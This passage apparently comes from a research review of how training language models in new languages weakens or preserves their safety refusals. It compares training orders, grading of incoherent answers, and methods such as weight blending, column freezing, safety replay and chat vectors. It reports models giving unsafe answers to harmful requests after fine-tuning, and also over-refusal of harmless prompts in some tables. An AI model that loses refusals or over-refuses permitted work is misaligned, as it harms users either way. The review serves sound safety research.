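| Correct, ordinary Basque instructions | 45% | 42% | 15% |
| Well-formed Basque | 58% | 76% | 37% |
| Correct, ordinary English instructions | 77% | 63% | 81% |

These gaps are too wide to be chance, but the comparison doesn't test the two orders, because the tuned chat model never went through a raw-text stage. It learned Basque only from translated instructions, so its Basque was weaker. Graders found it well formed in 58 of 100 answers, against 76 for the tuned Llama-eus. A developer following the chat-first order would normally also train the model on hundreds of millions of words of raw Basque text, which is the stage most likely to weaken its refusals.

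Corral and colleagues trained Llama-eus for 7.2 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate Sainz and colleagues used. Nobody knows how many of a chat model's English refusals would survive that training. The 90% in the table suggests only that refusals, at least in English, mostly survive a round of ordinary instruction tuning in another language.

Raw-text training can't have destroyed Llama-eus's refusals, since its base model had never learned any. The 15% result shows that a quarter of a million helpful instructions, even ones from an aligned model, may teach a base model almost nothing about refusing. A developer who follows the base-first order and stops after instruction tuning should expect something like this in English.

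This result is hard to reconcile with the other Basque study. The base-first model of Sainz and colleagues also started from Llama 3.1 8B and learned from instructions sampled from a Llama chat model, yet it gave unsafe answers to only 20% of the harmful English prompts. Sainz and colleagues used far more English instructions, a million, which may have included more refusals. They also used human graders instead of GPT-4o, and different prompts. They modelled theirs on XSTest, which pairs clearly unsafe questions with harmless ones that look similar, whereas AdvBench consists of blunt demands for harmful material. It is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed without running both models on both tests.

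### How each team scored answers that made no sense

The two Basque studies also reported conflicting safety results for the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which both tested in Basque without further training. Sainz and colleagues found that 8% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, while Sarasua and colleagues found that only 7% were safe.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies graded incoherent answers. Llama's chat model understands Basque poorly and often gives confused or irrelevant replies. Sainz and colleagues counted such replies as safe because they contained nothing harmful, and they attribute the model's low unsafe rate to this. The grading guidelines of Sarasua and colleagues had a third label, "unassessable", for answers too incoherent or irrelevant to judge. Their results give only the share of safe answers, so when that share is 7%, the other 93% appears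 to include unassessable answers as well as unsafe ones.

The choice affects more than the level of the numbers. Suppose that a chat model answers 100 harmful prompts before and after it learns a language, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful answers | 30 | 60 |
| Incoherent answers | 60 | 20 |
| Harmful, as a share of all answers | 30% | 60% |
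| Safe, as a share of all answers | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful, as a share of coherent answers | 75% | 75% |

The model is just as likely as before to refuse a request that it can answer coherently. But its unsafe rate and its share of safe answers have both doubled, so teams that report only one of these will reach opposite conclusions about whether language training made the model safer. Something like this may have happened in Basque. Training the same Llama chat model on Basque data raised its unsafe answers from 8% to 24% in one study and its safe answers from 7% to 23% in the other.

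The scoring could in principle account for the whole disagreement. If 7% of the answers were refusals, 8% were harmful and 85% were incoherent, both teams would be right. But that many incoherent answers seems unlikely, because the graders judged the model's Basque to be well formed in 37 of 100 answers to ordinary instructions. If the proportion was similar for harmful requests, about 30 in 100 answers were well-formed Basque but not safe. Some of those may have been irrelevant, but probably more than eight were harmful.

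Sarasua and colleagues also used a stricter standard for safety. Their guidelines classed an answer as unsafe if it gave hints or general examples that could help someone cause harm, even if it also explicitly refused. The other study could therefore have classed some of the same answers as safe.

Results from other languages fall between the two Basque figures. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in well-resourced languages and 43.9% in poorly resourced ones. The models' internal signal that a request was harmful was still present in the poorly resourced languages, but it was weaker and often not strong enough to produce a refusal.

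If that is right, teaching a chat model the language could strengthen the signal and recover refusals that the model can already produce. This would be a benefit of the chat-first order, and it would fit the improvement in the 70B Basque model. Aziz and colleagues didn't test this idea, because their remedy doesn't train the model further.

Incoherent answers are too common to ignore. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports a safety evaluation in which the grading model had a separate category for confused answers. About 44–45% of the responses from models fine-tuned on English fell into that category. Tiny Aya Global, the model they were fine-tuned from, already gave confused answers to around 30% of harmful prompts that mixed languages. Counting confused answers as unsafe instead of safe would change a model's unsafe rate by more than the difference between the two orders in either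 the Chinese experiment or that of Sainz and colleagues.

This probably doesn't do much to undermine the comparison of the two orders in the Chinese experiment, because GPT-4 gave the two models similar marks and both replied in Chinese nearly every time. Basque speakers also rated the language of Sainz and colleagues' two 8B models about equally, at 1,036 and 1,027, so incoherence is unlikely to have produced the gap between 24% and 44%.

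The study by Sarasua and colleagues is more vulnerable to this problem. The tuned chat model wrote worse Basque than the tuned Llama-eus, so more of its answers may have been labeled unassessable. If so, the gap in harmful answers would be wider than the 18-point gap in safe answers (23% for the chat model and 5% for Llama-eus). The number of answers under each label would settle this, but the team didn't publish it.

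It did publish a check on automatic grading, in which GPT-4o agreed with the human graders on 89% to 96% of the Basque safety labels for the three models in the table. However, GPT-4o rated more answers as safe than people did for every model. The figures were 14% against 7% for the untouched chat model, 26% against 23% for the tuned chat model, and 9% against 5% for Llama-eus. The gap was widest for the untouched chat model, which had the worst Basque. A team that uses a model as its grader could therefore overestimate the safety of its starting point and underestimate the improvement that follows.

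### Both starting points with proper safety tuning

Developers would most like to know how the two orders compare when the base-first model gets a serious safety stage and the same stage is available to the chat-first model, but no published experiment seems to have tested this while teaching a new language. *Adapting Chat Language Models* (2024) presents a method for training a chat model directly on raw text in the new language, and compares it with adding the maker's alignment back to a base model trained on that language. It reports competitive safety for the direct method. Both routes rely on the maker's alignment, so the comparison leaves out local tuning of a base model.

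Neuwinger and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment. They applied one set of multilingual safety data to both the base and official chat versions of Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. They fine-tuned each version on refusals of harmful requests, helpful answers to similar but harmless ones, and general instructions, then preference-tuned it on pairs of its own answers.

| Apertus 8B | From the base model | From the chat model |
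|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate after fine-tuning | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Unsafe rate after preference tuning | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| False refusals, multilingual test | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| False refusals, OR-Bench | 23.7% | 34.6% |
| School maths problems solved | 46.9% | 51.4% |

The unsafe rates are averages over harmful prompts in up to 60 languages, and the last three rows are for the finished models. Before this training, the official chat model had an unsafe rate of 10.3%. After the same tuning, the version built from it was almost no safer than the version built from the base model, as one would expect if later training overwrites earlier training.

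The starting point still affected other results. The version built on the chat model was better at maths and refused more of the prompts in OR-Bench, a test made up of requests that sound harmful but mostly aren't. The official chat model had refused 82.6% of those prompts, and some of that caution seems to have survived the retraining. (Neuwinger and colleagues found that around 20% of OR-Bench prompts do deserve a refusal.) The chat-based version also refused more of the second set of harmless multilingual prompts, 8.0% against 5.5%, but slightly fewer of the set in the table.

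The main limitation for a team choosing between the two orders is that Apertus didn't have to learn a new language in this experiment. The chat model's alignment was therefore intact when the safety tuning began, and the base model had no newly learned language skills to lose. The experiment also used far more safety data than most local teams have. The researchers expanded 2,000 harmful English prompts into a very large number of variants in 44 languages. They made the test prompts with the same template method, but from a separate set of originals. Two other safety tests that didn't use those templates gave similar results. On one, both finished models had an unsafe rate of 0.1%. On the other, which measures toxic output, the version built on the chat model scored 5.8 and the version built on the base model scored 7.1, where lower is better.

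## Experiments in keeping a chat model's safety while it learns the language

The chat-first models in the previous section learned their new languages without any training step to protect their refusals. In Huang and colleagues' Chinese experiment, the resulting model still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of prompts. Several teams have tried to reduce the loss of safety by changing the format of the training text, blending the trained weights with the original ones, or freezing some weights. Others replay safety examples during training, but they have tested this only on tasks such as maths, medicine and coding, not on learning a new language.

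### What raw text alone does to a chat model

Li and Lee (2024) made an early measurement of the damage to safety in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, with no instructions or safety examples. They then gave it prompts from ToxiGen, a test built around statements about minority groups, and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic continuations.

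On Chinese prompts, the training raised the rate of toxic continuations from 0.22% to 5.74%, a little under a quarter of the way to the Llama 2 base model's 24.8%. The English rate barely changed (0.03% to 0.05%). Truthfulness, however, fell more in English than in Chinese. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the English score fell from 44.6 to 40.2, most of the way to the base model's 39.0, while the Chinese score fell only from 49.7 to 48.5.

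Part of the rise in Chinese toxicity comes from the model switching its answers from English to Chinese. The original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, and it was almost never toxic in English. Li and Lee also tried freezing parts of the model or training only small added components, and the versions that wrote more Chinese were generally more toxic.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Output in Chinese | Toxic continuations, Chinese prompts |
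|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1% | 0.22% |
| Low-rank adapters, low learning rate | 29% | 0.79% |
| Feed-forward weights frozen | 64% | 3.31% |
| Last ten layers frozen | 76% | 4.69% |
| All weights trained | 84% | 5.74% |
| First ten layers frozen | 89% | 7.12% |
| Low-rank adapters, high learning rate | 91% | 7.97% |
| Base model | 79% | 24.80% |

The switch to Chinese doesn't fully explain the toxicity. If all the toxic continuations were in Chinese, about 3% of the Chinese text from the low-rate adapters was toxic, compared with 9% from the high-rate ones. This is a rough estimate, because Li and Lee measured the language of the output on different prompts. None of the simple remedies taught the model to write Chinese reliably while keeping its toxicity near the original level.

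Toxicity scores are a poor measure of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data in Newari and two invented languages was enough to weaken models' safeguards against such requests.

### InstructionCP: putting the text in the assistant's turn

A chat model sees every conversation in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Raw text has no such markers, so continued pretraining takes the model away from the format in which it learned to behave as an assistant. Chen, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *InstructionCP*, proposed adding the template to the training text:

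1. Open a user's turn and leave it empty.
2. Open the assistant's turn and put the text there, as if the assistant had written it.
3. Close the assistant's turn with the usual end marker.
4. Train the model to predict each next token, as in ordinary continued pretraining.

They applied this to Llama 3 8B Instruct, training it for ten passes over 0.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data without the template.

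| | Original chat model | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| Conversation score, English (out of 10) | 7.8 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Conversation score, Chinese (out of 10) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 51.6 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 52.7 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| ToxiGen toxicity, English | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
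| ToxiGen toxicity, Chinese | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Without the template, the model often added irrelevant text and failed to stop when it should, and its English conversation score fell by almost half. The original model's low Chinese score partly reflects its tendency to reply in English, because the grader was told to give such answers zero. The template had a similar effect in a smaller run with 70 million tokens of Japanese, where the Japanese conversation score rose from 4.9 to 6.6 with the template but was 4.8 without it. The team didn't report a safety test in Japanese.

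The safety results are much less clear. Training without the template raised Chinese toxicity from 0.14 to 0.26, and the template prevented nearly all of that rise. But the paper gives no unit for these scores. If they are percentages, as Li and Lee's evidently are, all three models were almost never toxic and the differences may be noise. If they are fractions, the template kept toxicity at 16% instead of 26%, which would be an important difference. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model could still handle toxic input, but they didn't measure how often it refused harmful requests.

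The method is also less suited to raw text than its description suggests. The team trained on instructions and answers, which they split into separate items and selected for low perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 15 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 15 equally likely tokens. The first version of the paper, *InstructionCP* (Chen and Lee, 2024), reports that instruction data with a perplexity of 15 or less worked, and contrasts it with Wikipedia text at 30 or more. Both versions list the need for easily predicted instruction data as a limitation.

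A team working on Basque or Hausa would struggle to meet this condition, because it has little instruction data and a model that is weak in a language predicts most real text in it poorly. Putting ordinary news articles in the assistant's turn might even do harm by teaching the model to write its answers like news articles. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects refusals.

### ElChat: blending the trained model with the original

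Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, accept that raw text will damage the chat model and try to repair it afterwards without further training. Their method, ElChat, has four steps:

1. **Add vocabulary.** Train a new tokenizer on the target language and add its 10,000 most frequent missing tokens to the model. Each new token starts with the average of the weights for the old pieces that used to spell it.
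2. **Train on raw text.** Run 500 million tokens through the model without the chat template. Only the token weights and the two layers at each end of the model change.
3. **Blend.** Mix each trained layer with the same layer of the original chat model.
4. **Copy back the special tokens.** Restore the original weights of the markers that structure a conversation, which the raw-text stage may have altered.

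The extra vocabulary matters most for scripts that the original tokenizer breaks into tiny fragments. With it, the models generated text in the new languages two to six times as fast. The training fits on a single data-centre GPU.

The blending step uses spherical linear interpolation. If *a* is a layer's original weights, *b* its trained weights and Ω the angle between them, the blended weights are

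$$\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b$$

The result is the original layer when α = 0 and the trained layer when α = 1. The formula follows an arc between the two sets of weights, while a plain average follows a straight line. The team got similar results with a plain average, probably because the angle between the two sets of weights is small. They set α to 0.7 for the outermost layers and 0.5 for the next ones in.

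A blend normally loses some of what the model has just learned. In the toy example with two weights, the original chat model scores 1 on refusal and −0.5 on language, and the chat-first model scores 0.4 and 1. A half-and-half average would score 0.7 and 0.25. ElChat kept more of the new language than this average would. It generally stayed within 3 points of the unblended model on tasks in the new languages, although it lost up to 5.9 points on some.

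Yamaguchi and colleagues tested ElChat on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They compared it with the chat-vector route, for which they trained the base models on the same text.

ElChat was better at following instructions and holding conversations in English in five of six comparisons. When both routes started from Llama 3.1, it led by 9.5 points on instruction-following and 25 points on school maths. Llama's average instruction-following score was 47% with both blending and copying, 39% without copying and 34% without blending. But ElChat didn't repair all the damage from the raw text, and its instruction-following score was up to 16 points below the original chat model's.

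On the tests that the paper groups under safety, all in the new languages, the results were mixed:

- **TruthfulQA.** ElChat beat the chat vector with both models, by 13 points on average with Llama 3.1. The chat vector left Llama about 11 points below the original chat model, while ElChat left it 1.4 points above.
- **ToxiGen and ImplicitHate.** The chat vector was often ahead on these two tests of hateful language, by up to 6 points on ToxiGen with Qwen2.5.

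ElChat's lower scores on the hate tests seem to have come from blending the original chat models' weights back in, since those models scored lowest of all. Without blending, ElChat scored much like the chat vector.

The higher scores are odd if the tests measure alignment, because the original chat models had all of their makers' safety training and the 500 million tokens of web text contained no deliberate safety examples. The scoring method probably explains the increase. For ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, the researchers checked whether the model considered a harmless sentence more probable than a hateful one, so the model had no request to refuse. A model that barely knows Amharic has little basis for telling the sentences apart, so learning the language can raise its score without changing how it behaves. TruthfulQA, which the researchers ran as a multiple-choice test, measures knowledge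 and reading ability as well as truthfulness.

The comparison doesn't establish which route produces a model that refuses more harmful requests, because a model could do well on all three tests and still explain in Telugu how to make a weapon. ElChat has a reasonable chance of preserving refusals. Moving the weights back toward the chat model might well restore them along with instruction-following, and most of the layers never changed, including layers 8–11, which Zong and colleagues found most useful for transferring refusals between models. Confirming this would require testing ElChat with harmful requests in both languages.

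### Freezing the weights that the chat model uses most

Much of the same team later tried to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, choose which weights to protect before the language training begins. They run 500 English examples of instructions and answers through the chat model and give every weight an importance score:

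$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

Here θ_ij is the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*, and ‖*X_j*‖ measures how active that input is across the examples. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is active. Each column of a weight matrix holds all the weights for one input. The team adds up the scores in each column, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the remaining weights on raw text.

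They tested this on the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open American model, with 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Their English safety suite tests how the model responds to harmful requests, unlike ToxiGen or TruthfulQA. The scores below are averages over the five languages, and higher is better.

| | English safety, 7B | English instruction-following, 7B | Reading in the new language, 7B | English safety, 13B |
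|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 85.1 | 67.5 | 33.4 | 82.1 |
| All weights trained | 79.7 | 45.6 | 39.3 | 73.7 |
| Random half of columns frozen | 83.5 | 60.8 | 39.4 | 78.3 |
| Most important half frozen | 85.0 | 66.9 | 40.3 | 80.5 |

Freezing the most important columns prevented almost all of the safety loss in the 7B model and about four-fifths of it in the 13B model, without hurting reading in the new language. Freezing random columns prevented around 70% of the loss in the 7B model and more than half in the 13B model, so much of the benefit may come simply from changing fewer weights. Low-rank adapters did less well. They preserved instruction-following in the 7B model, but its safety score fell to 82.4 and its reading score in the new languages fell to 31.8, below where it started.

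Ordinary training of all the 7B model's weights lowered its safety score by about 6% and its instruction-following score by 32%. These results count against Zhang and colleagues' argument that refusals are a narrow habit that any later training could easily disturb, since safety should then have fallen faster than general helpfulness. However, a model that has become bad at following instructions is also bad at following harmful ones, which can keep its safety score up. This concern applies much less to the model with the important columns frozen, which still followed instructions almost as well as the original.

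A team can use this method without access to the model maker's training data. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, to choose which columns to freeze, the 7B model scored 84.9 on safety after learning Igbo, compared with 85.1 when they used OLMo's own data. They recommend freezing about half the columns for general use. Freezing more protects English abilities better, but performance in the new language starts to decline at around 40%.

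This is the best evidence so far that a chat model can learn a language from raw text and keep its English refusals. But the team didn't test safety in any of the five new languages, and the English refusals may not carry over to them. The training was also short, and nobody has shown that freezing half the columns would still work over a run as long as Sainz and colleagues' Basque runs.

### Replaying safety examples

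Replay is an old method for reducing forgetting in which developers mix examples of an earlier task into the training for a later one. Including English web text in a language-training mixture is a form of replay, but it does little to preserve refusals. Safety replay adds harmful requests paired with good refusals, usually along with harmless requests that look similar.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared replay with other methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another. They first aligned the Llama 2 7B base model using 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on school maths, film review sentiment or coding. None of these tasks involved a new language.

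The method that did best overall was dark experience replay. It stores some safety prompts *x* together with the aligned model's raw output scores *z* for each possible next token. During later training, it adds a penalty when the model's scores *f_θ*(*x*) drift from the stored ones:

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

The stored scores contain more information than the refusal text alone because they also record which other words the aligned model could have produced. In most tests, the team stored one safety example for every 20 task examples, or 250 safety examples for maths.

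| Method | Unsafe rate after maths | Unsafe rate after coding | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Removing the part of each update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Penalising changes in the model's internal activations on the new data | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Merging the models after training | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
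| Penalising changes to important weights | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% |

Replay nearly eliminated unsafe answers but slightly lowered maths performance. In a harder version of the experiment, where a tenth of the maths data consisted of harmful examples, dark experience replay kept the unsafe rate to 2.3%. However, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% without protection. Cutting the number of stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the unsafe rate only to 3.5%.

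Some of these methods look unpromising for teaching a new language. Penalising changes in internal activations works without any safety data, but it would penalise the model for processing Basque text differently from before, which is the purpose of the training. Bach and colleagues tested a gradient-based filter on domain tasks. It preserves alignment by leaving out the examples with the largest gradients, but in an unfamiliar language those may be the examples that teach the model most. Replay doesn't interfere with learning the language in this way, because the safety examples can stay in English while the rest of the data is in the new language.

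The amount of replay needed is less certain. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and coding in turn. The model's safety score, which averages results on refusals, truthfulness and social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Making safety examples 10% of the training data raised the final score only to 64.8.

Their own method did better, reaching 85.2. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in weight space to which safe behaviour is most sensitive, collected in a matrix *V*. It then removes most of the part of each update *g* that points along those directions. In its strictest form the update becomes

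$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

After each subject, the method tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and replays safety examples for a few hundred steps if refusals have fallen by more than 5%. It also recalculates the sensitive directions. Without that step, the final score was 80.1, which fits Springer and colleagues' argument that training can reach sensitive directions even if it starts out avoiding them. With the full method, the model still lost about two points per subject.

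The absolute scores in this study warrant some caution. To average 91.4 over the three tests, the chat model would need at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA, even with perfect scores on the other two. Li and Lee measured 44.6 for the same model. A different way of scoring TruthfulQA might explain the gap, but the paper doesn't describe one.

Alssum and colleagues were also able to replay examples from the dataset they had used to align the model, which a language team usually can't do because makers of chat models rarely publish all of their safety data. A team can instead give the chat model harmful requests before the language training and store its refusals to replay. With an open-weight model, it can store the output scores as well. Sainz and colleagues did something similar by mixing the chat model's own English answers into the Basque training, but those answers were to general instructions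 and may have included few refusals.

How much safety data a language run needs is also unknown. In the maths experiment, one example in 20 was 250 examples. In a 500-million-token run, the same 5% would be 25 million tokens, or about 125,000 examples of 200 tokens each. If the number of different examples matters more than their share of the mixture, a few hundred refusals repeated throughout the run might be enough. A team could test this with fairly little compute by training two copies of a chat model on the same raw text, adding refusals saved from the original model to one copy's data, and testing both copies with harmful requests in English and the new language.

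## Adding the maker's alignment back by weight arithmetic

Language training cannot weaken refusals that are added after it. A developer can therefore teach the base model the language and then add the maker's alignment as the chat vector (the chat model's weights minus the base model's). The language training starts from the base model, as in the base-first order, but the alignment comes from the maker, as in the chat-first order.

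### Traditional Chinese

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the same seven categories of Chinese safety prompts they had used to compare the two orders. They added the vector to two versions of the Llama 2 13B base model, one trained only on raw Chinese text and the other also trained on their 80,000 Chinese instructions.

| Llama 2 13B | Unsafe answers | Answers in Chinese | Everyday questions (out of 10) |
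|---|---|---|---|
| Base-first | 21.4% | 99.9% | 6.13 |
| Chat-first | 7.9% | 99.9% | 6.46 |
| Raw text, then chat vector | 6.1% | 62.6% | 7.03 |
| Raw text, instructions, then chat vector | 3.4% | 100% | 7.37 |

Across 1,400 prompts, the model in the last row gave 47 unsafe answers and the chat-first model gave 110. That gap is too wide to be chance, and the data can't explain it, because both models learned from the same text and instructions. But the chat-first model was aligned before that training, whereas the other model had its alignment added afterward. This is good evidence that language training weakens a chat model's safety. The improvement was largest for crime, where unsafe answers fell from 14.5% to 2.5%.

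The result for adding the vector alone is weaker. That model gave 86 unsafe answers, which isn't clearly fewer than the chat-first model's 110, and more than a third of its answers weren't in Chinese. As in Li and Lee's experiment, answering in English probably makes the model look safer than it is.

Adding the vector afterward also seems to preserve general helpfulness better. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 models trained on 500 million new tokens and then given the vector scored 4 points higher on average than chat models trained directly on new text. After a billion tokens, the gap was 5 points. In a smaller test by Huang and colleagues, the 7B chat model scored 7.91 out of 10 on everyday questions in English, the Chinese-trained model with the vector scored 7.04, and a base-first model with Chinese instructions scored 1.64.

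### When the vector pulls the model back into English

Huang and colleagues also added the vector, at full and half strength, to Chinese-Alpaca and to Chinese-LLaMA, the Chinese-trained base model that Chinese-Alpaca was built on.

| Model | Unsafe, all categories | Unsafe, insults | Answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA, full vector | 0.7% | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, half vector | 16.2% | 47.5% | 99.9% |
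| Chinese-Alpaca, no vector | 1.7% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Chinese-Alpaca, full vector | 0.6% | 2.0% | 48.1% |
| Chinese-Alpaca, half vector | 0.4% | 1.5% | 100% |

With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA very rarely gave unsafe answers, but it replied in Chinese to only about one in five safety prompts. Halving the vector fixed the language problem but removed much of the alignment. The model gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the insult prompts, and its score on everyday questions fell from 7.07 to 4.61.

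In the earlier toy example with two weights, adding half the chat vector gives much less than half the alignment. Language training moved the weights to (−0.4, 0.8), and the chat vector is (1, 0). If the developer adds α times the vector, the refusal score is α − 0.4 and the language score is 1 − 0.5α. At full strength the scores are 0.6 and 0.5. At half strength they are 0.1 and 0.75, so the refusal score is five-sixths lower. This happens because language training pushed the refusal weight below its starting point, and part of the vector only offsets that loss.

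Adding the vector at half strength worked well for Chinese-Alpaca, which could already follow Chinese instructions. The merged model answered every prompt in Chinese and gave 6 unsafe answers out of 1,400, compared with 24 before the merge. In both sets of experiments, the best result came from tuning the model on local instructions first and then adding some or all of the vector.

### Basque, Welsh and Swahili

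Sarasua and colleagues tested the method more directly on refusals. Their DIPLomA model adds the full chat vector to Llama-eus, the Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on Basque, without any training on Basque instructions. Human graders judged 55 of its 100 answers to harmful Basque requests to be safe, compared with 23 for the chat model tuned on translated instructions and 7 for Meta's original chat model. GPT-4o rated 94% of DIPLomA's English answers safe, the same as for Meta's original.

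The merged model is most usefully compared with the version of Llama-eus that the team tuned on translated instructions, because both started from the same Basque-trained weights. The instruction-tuned model answered safely 5% of the time in Basque and 15% in English. The model with the chat vector answered safely 55% and 94% of the time, and it also answered more ordinary Basque instructions correctly (69% against 42%). A base-first team with no safety data would therefore do far better adding the vector than stopping after instruction tuning. The study had no true chat-first model to compare with the merged one.

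Even so, 55% is well short of 94%. Some of the other 45 answers may have been too incoherent to assess, but the model's Basque was well formed in 79 of 100 ordinary answers. If that rate held for harmful requests, about a quarter of its answers to them were in well-formed Basque but graders didn't consider them safe. The maker's English refusals evidently carried over only in part.

The team repeated the experiment with other models and languages, using GPT-4o as the only grader. In the table, "before" means the maker's chat model without any language training.

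| Model and language | Safe in the new language, before | After | Safe in English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Basque | 1% | 21% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Basque | 4% | 44% | 98% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 14% | 62% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Basque | 20% | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Welsh | 21% | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 26% | 79% | 94% | 95% |

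Safety in the new language rose sharply in every case, and the changes in English were all small enough that chance could explain them with 100 prompts. The safety rates themselves are less certain than the increases. GPT-4o rated 62% of the 8B model's Basque answers safe, while people rated 55% safe, and nobody checked its grading in Welsh or Swahili. The Welsh and Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, which the Hausa team found can soften harmful language.

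Among the Llama models, the larger ones ended up safer. The 1B model answered only 9% of ordinary Basque instructions correctly, so many of its answers to harmful requests may have made no sense. But Gemma 2 2B reached 85%, well above a Llama model four times its size, so the quality of the maker's safety training, or how much Basque the model already knew, may matter more than size. Sarasua and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

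### Why the training text should include English

The text that taught Llama-eus Basque was 20% English. The chat vector encodes behaviour that the maker trained largely in English, so it probably works best if the model still processes English much as it did before. In a chat-first run, the English would instead be there to preserve the model's refusals, which a base model doesn't have. Sarasua and colleagues tested the effect of the English by training another copy on Basque alone and adding the same vector.

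| Graded by GPT-4o | 80% Basque, 20% English | Basque only |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Basque | 62% | 72% |
| Safe, English | 94% | 72% |
| Correct, ordinary Basque instructions | 72% | 70% |
| Correct, ordinary English instructions | 76% | 10% |

Without English text, the model nearly stopped following English instructions, and its rate of safe answers to harmful English requests fell by 22 points. The evidence for a gain in Basque safety is much weaker, because with 100 prompts per model, a gap of ten points or more would appear by chance about one time in six.

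In English, refusals deteriorated less than general helpfulness, as in the OLMo experiment, but the 72% may be partly because the model can no longer follow harmful instructions either. Including some English in the mixture made almost no difference to results on ordinary Basque instructions.

### Chichewa and Māori: safety measured only in English

Several teams used versions of the method in 2026, and they tested safety much less thoroughly than the earlier studies. Zamir and colleagues, working at Microsoft, came closest. For each language they trained a Gemma 3 base model on raw text and then on instructions, which produced a language expert *E*. They then combined it with Google's own models using two coefficients:

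$$M(\alpha, \beta) = G_{PT} + \alpha\,(G_{IT} - G_{PT}) + \beta\,(E - G_{PT})$$

*G_PT* is Google's base model and *G_IT* its chat model, so α sets how much of the chat vector to add and β how much of the language training. The formula allows full strength for both. In practice the team required α and β to add up to 1. The base model then cancels out, and the result is a weighted average of the chat model and the language expert:

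$$M = \alpha\,G_{IT} + (1 - \alpha)\,E$$

They set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6 because these values gave the best average accuracy across Chichewa and English, and did not consider safety in the choice. The finished models therefore contain only 40% of Google's chat vector.

The table shows how the Chichewa models scored on three English tests of bias and toxicity. Higher scores are better on BBQ and ToxiGen, but lower is better on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic continuations.

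| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Google's chat model | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| 4B, language expert | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| 4B, merged | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| 12B, Google's chat model | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| 12B, language expert | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
| 12B, merged | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

The language expert is a base-first model without a safety stage, and it did worst on every test. In the 4B model, adding 40% of the chat vector closed about half of the gap on BBQ, 90% of it on ToxiGen and 75% of it on RealToxicityPrompts. A reduced vector worked far better here than in Chinese-LLaMA, possibly because the expert had already learned to follow instructions, as Chinese-Alpaca had. The Māori models showed much the same pattern.

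None of these English tests measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, so its safety in Chichewa and Māori is still an assumption. Zamir and colleagues say their merge preserves the original model's safety behaviour, but they warn that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. They recommend safety datasets for individual languages and separate guard models that screen for harmful content.

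### Iberian languages and Estonian: no safety test

In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) compared ways of merging models for Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on about 3.5 billion tokens of each language, then merged them with the makers' chat models. This suits a small group, which can do the language training once and merge the result with any later chat model built on the same base.

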